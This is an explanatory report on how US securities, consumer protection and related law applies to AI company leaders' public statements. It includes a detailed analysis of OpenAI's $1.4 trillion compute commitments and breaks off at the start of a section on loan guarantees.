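# How AI companies are held to what they say about money, compute, timelines and capabilities

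## The rules that apply to what a company's leaders say

Frontier AI developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. In the United States they include OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Anthropic, which makes Claude; Google; and SpaceXAI, the part of Elon Musk's SpaceX that makes Grok. In interviews, essays and social media posts, their leaders have said how much their companies earn and how much compute (the chips, data centers and power behind AI models) they plan to buy, predicted when AI will overtake people at various tasks, and promised to keep it safe. Investors act on such statements. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay asking AI companies to slow the improvement of their most advanced models. AI-related shares fell around the world the following Monday, as Randall reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI IPO paths diverge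 as firms sound alarm bells for civilization* (2026).

In the United States, several areas of law each cover part of what an AI company's leaders say in public. Securities law protects people who buy and sell shares, and consumer protection law protects customers. Charity law applies to OpenAI because it began as a nonprofit, and a few states have passed laws on frontier AI that cover some statements about safety. No single rule requires executives to tell the truth in public, and much of what they say falls outside all of these laws.

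### Facts, opinions, forecasts and promises

Courts treat a statement differently depending on whether it concerns a present fact, an opinion, a forecast or a promise.

A statement of present fact can be checked against the records that exist when it is made. For example, Anthropic's run-rate revenue (the revenue of a recent short period scaled up to a full year) passed $65 billion by the end of July 2026, according to Randall, and that figure can be checked against the company's books. The law is strictest with statements of this kind because their truth doesn't depend on what the speaker believed.

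Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told *Fortune* in September 2026 that a stock market listing now would be "ill-advised". This is an opinion, so financial records could not prove it wrong. An opinion can still mislead if the speaker does not hold it, or if the facts behind it are false or missing.

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science (research on making AI systems do what people intend) at Anthropic, made a forecast when he put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. Nobody can know whether a forecast is true when it is made, so the legal question is what the speaker knew and what warnings came with it. Hubinger's estimate is also an opinion, as many forecasts are.

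In 2023, OpenAI promised to give a fifth of its compute to safety research. Breaking such a promise is fraud only if a claimant can show that the speaker never meant to keep it, because the law treats a promise as a statement of the speaker's intention at the time. The Supreme Court decided a case of this kind in *Wharf (Holdings) v. United International Holdings* (2001), in which a company had sold an option on its stock while secretly intending not to honor it. Contract law can enforce a sincere promise, but only for someone who has a contract, and a pledge in a blog post usually doesn't create one.

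A single sentence can combine a fact with a forecast, as in "We have the chips under contract and will double our revenue next year." The federal appeals court that covers California held in *In re Quality Systems* (2017) that the special protection for forecasts does not extend to the factual part of such a sentence.

### Securities fraud under Rule 10b-5

The main American rule against securities fraud is Rule 10b-5, which the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator of the stock market, adopted in the 1940s. *Employment of manipulative and deceptive devices*, the rule's text in the eCFR, forbids "any person" to make an untrue statement of a material fact in connection with the purchase or sale of "any security". It also forbids leaving out a material fact if the omission would make the speaker's other statements misleading.

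The words "any security" cover shares in private companies. Shares in OpenAI are securities even though no exchange lists them, and so are shares that a private company's employees sell to outside investors. In 2018 the SEC charged Theranos, a private blood-testing company, and its founder Elizabeth Holmes with fraud over what they had told investors. Both settled without admitting or denying the allegations.

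The text of the rule is short, and courts and Congress have added most of what an investor must prove in a private lawsuit.

The investor must first show that a statement was false or misleading, and that it was material, meaning important enough that a reasonable investor would consider it in deciding whether to buy or sell. A wrong revenue figure would usually be material, while a wrong date in a speech rarely would.

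Investors must also show scienter, which means intent to deceive or recklessness. Honest error and ordinary carelessness are not enough. Since 1995, investors have had to state facts in their complaint that strongly suggest scienter before they can demand internal emails, and many cases end at this stage.

The investor must also show reliance, meaning that the statement played a part in the decision to trade. This is easier for shareholders of listed companies. Under *Basic Inc. v. Levinson* (1988), courts presume that the price in an efficient market reflects a company's public statements, so anyone who traded at that price relied on those statements indirectly. Private shares have no such market, so each investor has to prove reliance individually. An investor who saw the company's books and negotiated written guarantees before a funding round will struggle to show that a podcast remark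 influenced the decision.

Finally, the misstatement must have caused a loss. For a listed company, the usual evidence is a fall in the share price when the truth comes out. A private company's shares may go months without a price, so that evidence may not exist.

Only people who bought or sold the security can bring a private suit under Rule 10b-5. A citizen, customer or competitor who acted on a false statement but did not trade has no claim. The SEC can sue without proving reliance or loss, so it is more likely than investors to enforce the rule against a private company. The rule covers OpenAI, and it covered Anthropic before its listing, but the risk of a shareholder suit over a public remark is much smaller for a private company than for a listed one.

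### Half-truths and silence

Rule 10b-5 mostly allows a company's leaders to stay silent rather than lie. The leading case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Macquarie Infrastructure Corp. v. Moab Partners, L. P.* (2024). A Macquarie subsidiary stored liquid commodities, including a heavy fuel oil with close to 3% sulfur. In 2016 a United Nations agency adopted a 0.5% cap on sulfur in shipping fuel by 2020, and Macquarie did not discuss the cap in its public offering documents. In February 2018 Macquarie announced that customers had contracted for less storage, partly because the market for that oil was declining, and its share price fell 41%.

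Moab Partners, an investor, sued, arguing that an SEC regulation, Item 303, required Macquarie to disclose known trends likely to affect its revenue, and that failing to do so was fraud. The Court unanimously disagreed. Rule 10b-5 bars half-truths, which the Court described as "representations that state the truth only so far as it goes", but not pure omissions, in which a speaker says nothing and the circumstances give the silence no special meaning. Even when another regulation requires disclosure, an investor suing under this part of Rule 10b-5 must point to a statement that the missing fact made misleading. The SEC can still enforce Item 303.

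Suppose an AI company has signed a letter of intent to lease a data center, a document that usually binds neither side to complete the deal. A chief executive who never mentions the data center has misled nobody under *Macquarie*, but one who tells investors that the company "has secured" the capacity, without saying that either side can walk away, has told a half-truth. Saying more about a subject can oblige a leader to disclose more about it, which is one reason lawyers often advise their clients to say less.

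### The registration statement

A company has much less freedom to stay silent in its registration statement, the document it files before it first sells shares to the public. For most American companies, this is a form called the S-1. Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 lets buyers sue if the registration statement contains an untrue statement of a material fact, omits a material fact that the law requires, or omits one needed to keep the rest of the document from misleading. In *Macquarie* the Court contrasted this wording with that of Rule 10b-5, noting that Section 11 creates liability for a failure to speak.

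Buyers suing under Section 11 do not have to prove intent to deceive. They also do not have to prove that they relied on the misstatement, as Hunton's *Omnicare Clarifies Standards for Liability for Statements of Opinion Under Section 11* notes. The Supreme Court has long described the company's liability as strict, according to *The Supreme Court rules on securities issuers' liability for misleading statements*, a commentary by Robbins Geller, a law firm that represents investors. It is strict because Congress wanted full and fair disclosure when the public first hands over its money, and the company writes the registration statement, holds the records behind it and receives the proceeds. If the statement is wrong, the company is liable even if everyone involved acted in good faith. Directors, underwriters and the officers who sign can defend themselves by proving that they investigated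 with reasonable care, but the company cannot.

Section 11 covers only the registration statement, not interviews, essays or posts. Damages cannot exceed the shares' offering price. Under *Slack Technologies v. Pirani* (2023), buyers must also trace their shares to the registration statement they challenge, which becomes hard once shares not covered by that statement are trading too.

### Opinions and puffery

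In *Omnicare, Inc. v. Laborers District Council Construction Industry Pension Fund* (2015), the Supreme Court set out how to treat opinions in a registration statement. Omnicare, which supplied pharmacy services to nursing homes, had said in its registration statement that it believed its contracts complied with federal and state law. The federal government later sued, alleging that Omnicare had taken kickbacks from drug manufacturers, and pension funds that had bought the stock sued under Section 11. A federal appeals court ruled that the funds needed to show only that the opinion was wrong.

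The Supreme Court has held that a sincere opinion is not an untrue statement of fact just because it proves mistaken, since anyone who says "we believe" admits they could be wrong. Justice Elena Kagan wrote, as quoted in the ABA Journal, that Section 11 of the Securities Act is not "an invitation to Monday morning quarterback an issuer's opinions".

Opinions can still create liability. The U.S. Supreme Court (2015) pointed out that every opinion affirms that the speaker holds it, so an insincere opinion is a false statement. An opinion may also contain a factual claim. Bloomberg Law's *Omnicare's Square Peg Problem* gives the example of a company that offers an opinion about its product and mentions a patented technology that it does not use.

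The Court's treatment of omissions has the most bearing on AI companies. A reasonable investor assumes that an opinion in a formal filing rests on some appropriate inquiry. If the company omits facts about what it checked or knew that conflict with what the investor would assume, the opinion is misleading even if the company believed it. Kagan's example was a company that declares its conduct lawful without consulting a lawyer. An AI developer would be in a similar position if it wrote "we believe our model is safe to release" in a registration statement after running no tests or ignoring the results.

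The Court also said that a company need not disclose every fact that undercuts its opinion, because investors understand that forming an opinion involves weighing competing facts. One junior lawyer's doubts would not make the company's view misleading if several senior colleagues had approved it, and the same presumably goes for a lone dissenting safety researcher. Investors must also identify the particular facts the company left out, not merely complain that it gave no basis for its opinion. *Omnicare* was a Section 11 case, but several federal appeals courts have since applied its reasoning to fraud claims under Rule 10b-5, an extension that a Bloomberg Law title compares to a square peg.

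Courts use the term puffery for statements too vague to count as either fact or opinion, meaning praise or optimism so general that no reasonable investor would rely on it. "Our most exciting model yet" is puffery, but "our model scored 90% on this test" is not. The doctrine also covers general statements about a company's ethics. In *Singh v. Cigna* (2019), a federal appeals court in New York dismissed a suit over a health insurer's code of ethics, calling its language about the importance of integrity and obeying the law a textbook example of puffery. By that reasoning, an AI company's statement that it takes safety seriously will seldom support a securities claim, though a statement that it completes a named test before every release could.

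### The safe harbor for forecasts

In 1995 Congress created a safe harbor that shields certain forward-looking statements from private lawsuits. The U.S. Code defines these statements broadly to include projections of revenue, earnings and capital spending; management's plans and objectives, including plans for products; and the assumptions behind any of these. A prediction that AI in general will outperform human experts by some year fits the definition less clearly, unless it is an assumption behind the company's own plans or projections.

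A company can use the safe harbor in two main ways. It can label the statement as forward-looking and attach "meaningful cautionary statements" that identify important factors that could change the outcome. The safe harbor also applies if the investor fails to prove that the speaker actually knew the statement was false. This is harder than proving ordinary scienter because recklessness is not enough. Several appeals courts treat the two protections as independent, so a forecast with proper cautions is protected even if the executive who made it did not believe it.

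To qualify for the protection for cautioned statements, someone making a spoken forecast has to say that it is forward-looking and that actual results might differ materially, and point listeners to a readily available document that lists the risks. This is why earnings calls open with legal boilerplate. An executive of a listed company who makes a forecast on a podcast without these steps loses that protection, though an investor would still have to prove that the executive knew the forecast was false. The statute does not itself require anyone to update an outdated forecast.

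The safe harbor for forward-looking statements doesn't protect private companies, because it applies only to companies that already file reports with the SEC. It also excludes forecasts made in connection with an initial public offering (IPO), a company's first sale of shares to the public. The U.S. Code's *Application of safe harbor for forward-looking statements* repeats these exclusions for suits under the Securities Act, including Section 11 suits.

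Nvidia's chief executive has more statutory protection than OpenAI's when making a revenue forecast, but the difference is smaller in practice. Courts have developed a doctrine called "bespeaks caution", which protects forecasts accompanied by adequate warnings. Venable's *Forward-Looking Statements* (2024) explains that private companies can use it too. A private company also faces fewer investors who could prove reliance and loss.

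The exclusion for initial public offerings (IPOs) probably matters more. Amanda M. Rose, a law professor, told the SEC in a comment letter that the exclusion prevents nearly all public disclosure of management's projections around IPOs in practice, which harms reasonable investors. If she is right, what an AI company expects to earn will seldom appear in the document that carries the strictest liability, and people will have to rely on interviews, leaks and analysts' estimates.

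### Consumer protection law

People who use AI products but don't own shares have to rely on consumer protection law. The Federal Trade Commission Act forbids unfair or deceptive acts or practices in commerce. To decide whether a claim is deceptive, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) considers whether it would probably mislead consumers acting reasonably and whether it would matter to their choices. The FTC need not prove intent. Individual consumers cannot sue under the Act, but they can sue under some state laws. California's Unfair Competition Law, for example, bars unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices as well as misleading advertising, and both the state's attorney general and private people who have lost money can sue under it. These laws apply to both listed and private companies. In June 2026, days after OpenAI filed for a listing, a coalition of 42 state attorneys general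 opened an investigation into the company, as Stan reported in *42 state AGs probe OpenAI days after IPO filing* (2026). New York's attorney general demanded documents on subjects including advertising, user data and the treatment of minors. OpenAI said that it was cooperating and took the concerns seriously. Consumer law is best suited to statements about products. A chief executive's remark about financing or about the year 2030 is harder to challenge under it, because few customers choose a chatbot on that basis.

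### What leaders may leave unanswered

No general rule requires the leader of a private company to answer questions from journalists or podcast hosts. Private companies generally do not publish accounts. Their investors may negotiate a right to see the figures, and employees who receive stock may be entitled to some information, but neither arrangement makes that information public.

Much of the pressure on company leaders comes from the press, insiders and analysts rather than from formal rules. In 2026, while Anthropic was still private, the public learned from the news outlet The Information that the company had agreed to $517 billion of compute commitments in 11 months. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, announced on X that he had resigned because he thought the companies were "gambling with our lives". Analysts compare what companies say with what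 they do. Gil Luria of the investment bank D.A. Davidson told CNBC that companies serious about slowing down would stop listing shares, buying compute and training models, and that they were not saying they would do this. Such pressure can embarrass a leader into clarifying a statement, but it cannot force anyone to produce a document.

Once a company is listed, it must file annual reports with audited accounts and unaudited quarterly reports. It must also disclose certain major events, such as important new contracts outside its ordinary business, within days. It may not give material news to favored analysts before the public gets it. Its executives can still refuse to answer questions, and the law does not require them to publish forecasts. *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company* (Gerut, 2026) reports that SpaceX's results for the third quarter of 2026 gave capital spending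 of $19.6 billion but no full-year forecast, though analysts were waiting for one.

SpaceXAI also came under these rules through SpaceX. SpaceX had recently merged with xAI, Musk's AI company, when it raised $75 billion in its IPO (Ruwitch, *SpaceX blasts off with a record-breaking $75 billion IPO*, 2026). Its shares began trading on June 12, 2026 (The Straits Times, *SpaceX value surges past $2 trillion in historic IPO debut*, 2026). SpaceXAI therefore publishes no separate accounts as a listed company, and its results appear within SpaceX's. Gerut put the AI segment's third-quarter revenue at $7.56 billion. That total combines Grok, the social network X and computing capacity leased to other companies, including Anthropic, so readers cannot tell from it how much Grok earns.

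The SEC may loosen these rules. Its chairman, Paul Atkins, would welcome changes to the limits on what companies can say around the time they go public, according to Insurance Journal's *SEC Chairman Eyes 'Gun-Jumping' Rule Changes to Spur More IPOs* (2026). Husch Blackwell's *SEC Proposes Sweeping Reforms to Public Company Securities Offerings and Reporting Requirements* describes an SEC proposal to give many more companies the freedom to communicate during offerings that large, established ones already have. Another proposal would let listed companies report every six months instead of every three. It had not been adopted by late November 2026, when Knowledge at Wharton's *How Would Semi-Annual Reporting Affect Firms, Investors, and Capital Formation?* (2026) argued that the SEC had overstated the proposal's benefits and understated its harms.

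| Company | Status in December 2026 | What securities law makes it publish |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Private. Filed confidentially for a listing in June 2026; Altman's remarks in September put the listing off to at least 2027 | No regular accounts. Brief notices of some private share sales. Its registration statement must become public before it sells shares in an IPO |
| Anthropic | Listed since November 19, 2026 | Registration statement, already public; from now on, annual and quarterly reports and prompt notice of certain major events |
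| SpaceX, including SpaceXAI | Listed since June 12, 2026 | The same kinds of document, for SpaceX as a whole, with results for its AI segment |
| Alphabet, including Google and Google DeepMind | Listed | Annual and quarterly reports and notices of major events, for the whole group and its segments |
| Microsoft, Meta and Amazon | Listed | The same periodic reports and notices, for each group and its segments |
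| Nvidia and Oracle, which supply AI developers | Listed | The same periodic reports and notices, including material facts about their deals with AI developers where the disclosure rules call for them |

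## OpenAI's $1.4 trillion of compute commitments

In late October 2025 Sam Altman said on a livestream that OpenAI had made about $1.4 trillion of commitments to buy or lease compute. Brad Gerstner, the founder of Altimeter Capital, an investment firm that owns OpenAI shares, then asked him how a company with $13 billion of revenue could make such commitments. Gerstner called it the biggest question he had heard all week. The conversation was on BG2, a podcast Gerstner hosts, and was posted on October 31. The other guest was Satya Nadella, chief executive of Microsoft, which owned about 27% of OpenAI.

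### What Altman answered

Altman's full answer, in the transcript of BG2's *All things AI w @altcap @sama & @satyanadella* (2025), is longer and more careful than the lines that made headlines. He began by disputing the revenue figure: "We're doing well more revenue than that" (Ma, 2025, *Sam Altman says OpenAI's revenue is 'well more' than reports*). Then he told Gerstner, "if you want to sell your shares, I'll find you a buyer," and added, "enough." He said many of the people who publicly worried about OpenAI's spending would be thrilled to own its stock. He rarely wished that OpenAI were a listed company, he said, but he would love to tell those predicting its collapse to short the stock, or bet that its price will fall, and to see them "get burned on that".

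Altman said OpenAI's revenue was already growing steeply and that the company planned for steep growth to continue. He called the spending a "forward bet" that ChatGPT would keep growing, that OpenAI would become an important seller of AI cloud computing, that its planned consumer devices would matter, and that AI able to automate science would create great value. "We might screw it up," he said. He also described the opposite risk, that without the compute OpenAI could not build its models or earn the revenue. Nadella said OpenAI had beaten every business plan of its that he had seen, though he was not a neutral witness, since Microsoft is a large shareholder in OpenAI and one of its suppliers.

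Later in the conversation, when Gerstner suggested that revenue might pass $100 billion in 2028 or 2029, Altman replied, "How about 27?" Ma points out that OpenAI had earlier forecast $100 billion for 2029, according to sources who spoke to the *New York Times*, and that Microsoft's latest results implied a loss of about $12 billion at OpenAI in a single quarter. Altman was also more open about the danger of long compute contracts than he had been in his reply about the $1.4 trillion. He said that a glut of compute would certainly come at some point, and that if cheap energy arrived at scale, many people would be "extremely burned" by contracts they had already signed. He estimated that the cost of a given level of AI ability had been falling about 40-fold a year, and called that rate scary for anyone building infrastructure.

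Altman's reply drew criticism online. The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says revenue is "well more" than $13 billion* called Gerstner's question entirely fair. Gerstner said people were reading too much into Altman being "feisty" and that the two had laughed about it afterwards.

On November 6 Altman gave a fuller answer in a post on X. Reuters' *BRIEF-OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Says We Do Not Have Or Want Government* (2025) lists its main points. OpenAI expected to end 2025 with a run rate above $20 billion and to reach hundreds of billions by 2030. It was "looking at commitments of about $1.4 trillion over the next 8 years". It neither had nor wanted government guarantees for its data centers.

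### Facts, forecasts and promises in the answer

"Well more revenue than that" is a statement of present fact that can be roughly checked against later figures. *OpenAI forecasts its revenue will top $280 billion in 2030* (Ghaffary, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, said annualized revenue topped $20 billion in 2025, up from about $6 billion a year earlier. If that rate climbed steadily over the twelve months, OpenAI took in about $13 billion. Both men could therefore have been right, since Gerstner gave revenue for the whole of 2025, while Altman, speaking in the present tense at the end of October, may have meant the current pace of sales. A listener who thought Altman was denying the full-year figure would probably have been mistaken, and a written answer giving both numbers would have prevented that.

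The offer to find a buyer was a casual promise to one shareholder, but it also implied that demand for OpenAI shares was strong. Evidence from the time supports this. *Sam Altman sometimes wishes OpenAI were public* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) noted that current and former employees had sold shares that month at a $500 billion valuation. Four months later OpenAI announced $110 billion of new investment at a valuation of $730 billion before the new money. Demand had weakened by the end of 2026, though that does not make the 2025 remark false. The Chinese business site 虎嗅网 reported in *OpenAI被困在增长里* (2026) that OpenAI had cut the target for its latest funding round from $30 billion to $20 billion and had raised only about $11 billion by November 6.

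Altman's statements about growth were forecasts, and the one with the earliest date, a run rate above $20 billion by the end of 2025, came true. His "How about 27?", about when revenue would reach $100 billion, is harder to classify because he phrased it as a question, but investors could easily have heard it as a forecast. *OpenAI's Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026) reports that annualized revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November 2026, roughly the same as two months earlier and 20% below what the company had hoped for. Reaching $100 billion in 2027 would take a sharp recovery in growth. An OpenAI spokesman responded that the company was still in the very early stages of realizing the technology's economic potential and that its advertising business was growing rapidly.

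The statutory safe harbor did not cover these forecasts because OpenAI was private. Sam Altman's warning that "we might screw it up" is probably too general for the "bespeaks caution" doctrine, but his warning that a shortage of compute would hold back revenue was more specific.

The $1.4 trillion figure is the hardest to classify because OpenAI has described it both as a fact and as a plan. "We have committed" states a fact about existing agreements, while "we are looking at commitments" describes a plan. Whether the figure is true therefore depends on what the agreements required.

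### $175 billion a year

$1.4 trillion spread evenly over eight years is $175 billion a year, almost nine times a run rate of $20 billion. Gerstner had spoken of four or five years, which would mean $280 billion to $350 billion a year. Altman's longer period therefore removed a good part of the apparent gap, even without revenue growth.

An even spread is still a poor guide to what OpenAI would owe in a given year, because data centers take years to build and a customer generally starts paying for one when it opens. Suppose, for illustration, that the bill were $30 billion in the first year and grew by 48.5% each year. It would total about $1.4 trillion over eight years, with about $478 billion due in the eighth. Compared with paying $175 billion a year, this schedule is much easier to meet at the start and much harder at the end. The whole plan therefore depends on the revenue forecast for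 the later years, which is why Altman's answer was mostly about growth.

The average also treats every dollar as equally certain, even though only some of the agreements behind the total obliged OpenAI to pay.

### What "commitment" can mean

A letter of intent is the loosest kind of commitment and usually binds neither side. In September 2025 Nvidia and OpenAI announced one under which OpenAI would install at least 10 gigawatts of Nvidia systems (compute deals are often measured by the electricity the equipment draws), and Nvidia would invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI as the systems were installed. Neither company had to break a contract to replace that investment with a $30 billion purchase of OpenAI shares in early 2026. Tech Times' *NVIDIA OpenAI Investment Shrinks From $100B to $30B* (2026) describes the change, and OpenAI's *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026) confirms the $30 billion.

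An option gives the buyer a right to purchase more, but no duty to. In announcements, the words "up to" often signal something like an option, and press coverage often leaves them out. In a staged contract, the buyer's obligations arise one phase at a time, perhaps only after the supplier has found financing or finished a building. OpenAI's agreement for a site in Pike County, Ohio, seems to have features of both. According to *Nvidia Will Back First Phase of OpenAI Project* (2026), a Bloomberg story in Deccan Chronicle, OpenAI agreed to secure up to roughly 8 gigawatts there, with the first 800 megawatts expected by 2028. Nvidia will back the first phase with as much as $105 billion.

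Even a firm contract may be easy to leave. In May 2026, Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for compute through May 2029, or up to $45 billion, but either side can cancel on 90 days' notice (Parekh, 2026, in *AI*). If Anthropic gave notice, it would owe about $3.75 billion more, a twelfth of that maximum.

Take-or-pay contracts are much stricter, because the buyer owes a minimum payment whether or not it uses the service. Anthropic has such contracts with Google, Amazon and Microsoft. It disclosed in its listing documents that it can end them if the supplier commits a serious breach and fails to fix it, but not merely because demand for its products is lower than expected.

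A lease commits a tenant to pay for a building or equipment over a fixed term, though a signed lease may still depend on the landlord obtaining permits or a loan. If a cloud company leases a data center and resells the capacity to an AI developer, adding the lease to the cloud contract counts part of the cost of that capacity twice.

### Sorting OpenAI's deals

OpenAI has not published a list of the deals that made up the $1.4 trillion. In his question, Gerstner mentioned about $500 billion for Nvidia, $300 billion for AMD and Oracle, and $250 billion for Microsoft's Azure cloud. If he meant $300 billion each for AMD and Oracle, these add up to $1.35 trillion, close to Altman's total. The Nvidia purchases, which at the time were based on the letter of intent, would be more than a third of that.

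*OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026), from the market news site AIStockWire, has the fullest public count of signed contracts. It put OpenAI's at $730.4 billion in mid-November 2026, taking each contract at face value and including "up to" amounts. Oracle accounts for about $300 billion, Microsoft for $250 billion, and two smaller suppliers, CoreWeave and Cerebras, for $42.4 billion together. Amazon alone could account for the remaining $138 billion or so, since its contracts with OpenAI and Anthropic total $248 billion. If so, the count includes no chip purchases from Nvidia, AMD or Broadcom.

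| Partner | Announced size | Type of commitment, as far as the record allows |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia (September 2025) | At least 10 gigawatts of systems, with up to $100 billion invested in OpenAI | Letter of intent. A $30 billion share purchase later replaced the planned investment |
| AMD and Broadcom (October 2025) | 6 and 10 gigawatts of chips | Plans for delivery in stages over several years |
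| Oracle | About $300 billion | Signed contract, cancellation terms not public |
| Microsoft | $250 billion | Signed contract, cancellation terms not public |
| Amazon | About $138 billion, by subtraction | Signed contracts, cancellation terms not public |
| CoreWeave and Cerebras | $42.4 billion | Signed contracts that OpenAI can partly cancel |
| Pike County, Ohio (August 2026) | Up to about 8 gigawatts | Staged agreement, with Nvidia backing the first phase |

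A year after the podcast, the signed contracts outsiders could find totaled about half of $1.4 trillion, and OpenAI had announced some of these deals only after Altman gave his figure. Of the items Gerstner listed, only the Oracle and Microsoft deals, worth about $550 billion together, clearly appear in the count as signed contracts with a price. The rest was probably a mix of letters, plans and estimates of what the announced capacity would cost. Calling all of it "commitments" overstated how much OpenAI was bound to buy, at least in the ordinary sense of the word.

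It is unclear how firmly even OpenAI's signed contracts bind it. AIStockWire based its count on suppliers' filings and company announcements, and found nothing about whether OpenAI could cancel $688 billion of the total. Anthropic's terms are better known because its listing required it to disclose them. AIStockWire marks $441.7 billion of Anthropic's contracts as non-cancelable and another $218 billion as partly cancelable. This difference reflects what each company has had to publish, and OpenAI's contracts may turn out to be just as strict.

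OpenAI's balance sheet would not settle the matter either, because it leaves out most of what the company has committed to buy. According to *OpenAI's light balance sheet faces a hard IPO look* (Dina, 2026), which drew on reporting by The Information, OpenAI had no debt, less than $750 million of lease liabilities and roughly $665 billion of purchase commitments on March 31, 2026. This is normal accounting, since a company does not generally record a debt for computing services it has yet to receive, and a lease goes onto the balance sheet only when it begins. Audited accounts usually describe large purchase commitments in the notes, but OpenAI does not publish those notes.

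### From $1.4 trillion to $600 billion to $856 billion

The $1.4 trillion figure changed several times after 2025. In February 2026, a person familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that OpenAI was telling investors it planned to spend about $600 billion on compute by 2030. Bloomberg's Ghaffary compared this with the earlier claim of more than $1.4 trillion, and many readers took it as a retreat. Futurism said the new target was well under half of the original commitment and suggested that Altman had noticed the company "may be in way over its head".

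The two figures cover different periods, however. The original eight-year period runs from late 2025 to 2033, while the February plan stopped at 2030. OpenAI could spend $600 billion by 2030 and another $800 billion over the next three years, which would make both figures correct. The figures may also have measured different things. Parekh puts the cost of a gigawatt of AI data center at $50 billion or more and reports that OpenAI told investors in April 2026 that it planned to have 30 gigawatts by 2030. That much capacity would cost at least $1.5 trillion. The original figure may therefore have been close to the full cost of the capacity OpenAI wanted, whoever paid to build it, and the February figure may have been what OpenAI itself expected to spend. This is only a guess, because OpenAI has not published a reconciliation of the two figures.

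In July, OpenAI prepared a presentation for a computing deal that put its spending on computing power and infrastructure at about $856 billion from 2026 to 2030. The *Financial Times* obtained the presentation. The figure is about 43% more than the $600 billion in OpenAI's February plan. Stan (2026) compares the two in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*, and cautions that the February figure covered "compute" and the July one "computing power and infrastructure", so part of the increase may come from a wider definition. The July projection was almost back to the pace implied by the $1.4 trillion, since five years at Altman's average of $175 billion a year would come to $875 billion.

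Parekh wrote in September that OpenAI forecast about $750 billion of compute spending through 2030, up from $665 billion earlier in the year. The lower number matches the total that Dina described as purchase commitments. If the two figures are the same, Parekh presented as a forecast what Dina presented as an obligation, and the difference matters for judging whether OpenAI could slow its spending.

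OpenAI's projected cash burn fell even as its planned build-out grew. In May it expected to spend $305 billion more than it took in between 2026 and 2030, and by July it expected $278 billion. Stan explains that this is possible because partners finance much of the build-out. A partner builds a data center with its own or borrowed money, and OpenAI pays for the capacity as it uses it.

Higher expected sales may also have helped reduce the projected burn. In February OpenAI forecast revenue of more than $280 billion for 2030, and by the July presentation the forecast was $350 billion. According to *OpenAI算了笔惊人的账* (2026), from the Chinese financial site 中财网, the presentation showed total revenue of $840 billion through 2030. That is slightly less than the planned spending on compute and infrastructure alone. To grow from about $36 billion in 2026 to $350 billion in 2030, revenue would have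 to rise about 77% a year for four years. If sales fall short, the improvement in projected burn could disappear quickly.

虎嗅网 reported in December that OpenAI expected to burn $45 billion in 2026, 80% more than it had forecast at the start of the year, and another $40 billion in 2027.

All these later figures are plans and forecasts that OpenAI gave to investors or business partners, and most became public through leaks. Plans for a fast-growing company ought to change, so a revised figure is not evidence that the earlier one was dishonest. It would be a problem if OpenAI had shown investors one figure while relying internally on another, but nothing in the reporting establishes that it did.

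### Whether OpenAI owed the public a better answer

Defenders of OpenAI point first to its flexibility. Gerstner argued on his show that OpenAI could stretch out its investments if growth slowed. His argument is convincing for letters of intent, options and later project stages, but nobody outside the companies can tell whether it holds for the $688 billion of contracts with undisclosed cancellation terms.

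OpenAI's defenders also say that investors understood what they were investing in. The company's plans already showed large annual losses through 2028 and a profit by 2030 (Smith, 2025, *OpenAI says it plans to report stunning annual losses through 2028*), and investors then put in more than $100 billion. In April 2026, Wedbush analyst Dan Ives called the company "strongly positioned", although ChatGPT had reportedly missed an internal target of a billion weekly users (Estrada, 2026, *OpenAI is 'strongly positioned,' says Wedbush's Dan Ives*). Partner financing only partly supports this defense. It lowers the cash OpenAI needs at the start, but the partner then depends on OpenAI's payments to recover its spending, so some of the risk moves to the partner's shareholders and lenders.

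The legal defense is stronger, since Altman did not have to answer Gerstner. But OpenAI had chosen to announce the $1.4 trillion, and Altman had already told reporters in August 2025 to expect "trillions of dollars" of spending on data centers (Fortune, 2025). A buyer of OpenAI shares who heard that the company had "committed" $1.4 trillion, but not that much of it was optional, could argue that the statement was a half-truth, but the rest of a fraud claim would be difficult to prove.

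Critics worry more about people who never bought OpenAI shares. 中财网 observed that Nvidia, Oracle and SoftBank's data center business all depend heavily on OpenAI's orders for their future revenue. On October 8, 2026, the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI's annualized revenue was approaching $50 billion, although a figure of about $70 billion had been circulating among investors. The report attributed the gap to different ways of counting. *Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) says that CoreWeave's shares fell 8% that day, Oracle's 6% and Nvidia's 3%, but cautions that the timing does not prove the report caused the falls. Technology shares fell again on December 4 after reports that OpenAI was missing its revenue targets, according to Slashdot's *Fears Over OpenAI Missing Revenue Targets Prompt Tech Sell-Off* (2026), which quotes the *Guardian*.

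Utilities have to decide on power plants and transmission lines years before a data center opens. In Ohio, OpenAI has an option to take up to 8 gigawatts but may stop at 800 megawatts, which doesn't tell utilities enough to plan the grid. A gigawatt can supply a city the size of San Francisco, by Parekh's comparison. If a utility builds for 8 gigawatts and the demand never comes, its other customers may end up paying for the unused equipment.

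The critics have the stronger policy argument, but the law gives the people they worry about little recourse against OpenAI. Utility customers did not trade OpenAI's shares, and a supplier's shareholders are little better off. In *Menora Mivtachim Insurance v. Frutarom Industries* (2022), a federal appeals court in New York held that investors cannot sue a company under Rule 10b-5 for misstatements about itself if they bought another company's shares. Someone who bought Oracle shares because of OpenAI's promised spending would have to base a claim on what Oracle itself had said about the contract. The SEC does not face that restriction, though it would still have to prove that a statement was materially false or misleading.

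## OpenAI's statements on government loan guarantees

Altman's answer to Gerstner left unclear who would bear the loss if OpenAI could not pay for the compute it planned to buy. On November 5, 2025, five days after the podcast appeared, OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, suggested that the federal government might carry some of that risk. She retracted the suggestion the same night, and Altman rejected it the next day. But OpenAI had asked for a different kind of loan guarantee in an October letter to the White House, and critics cited that letter to challenge his denial.

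### From the letter to the denial

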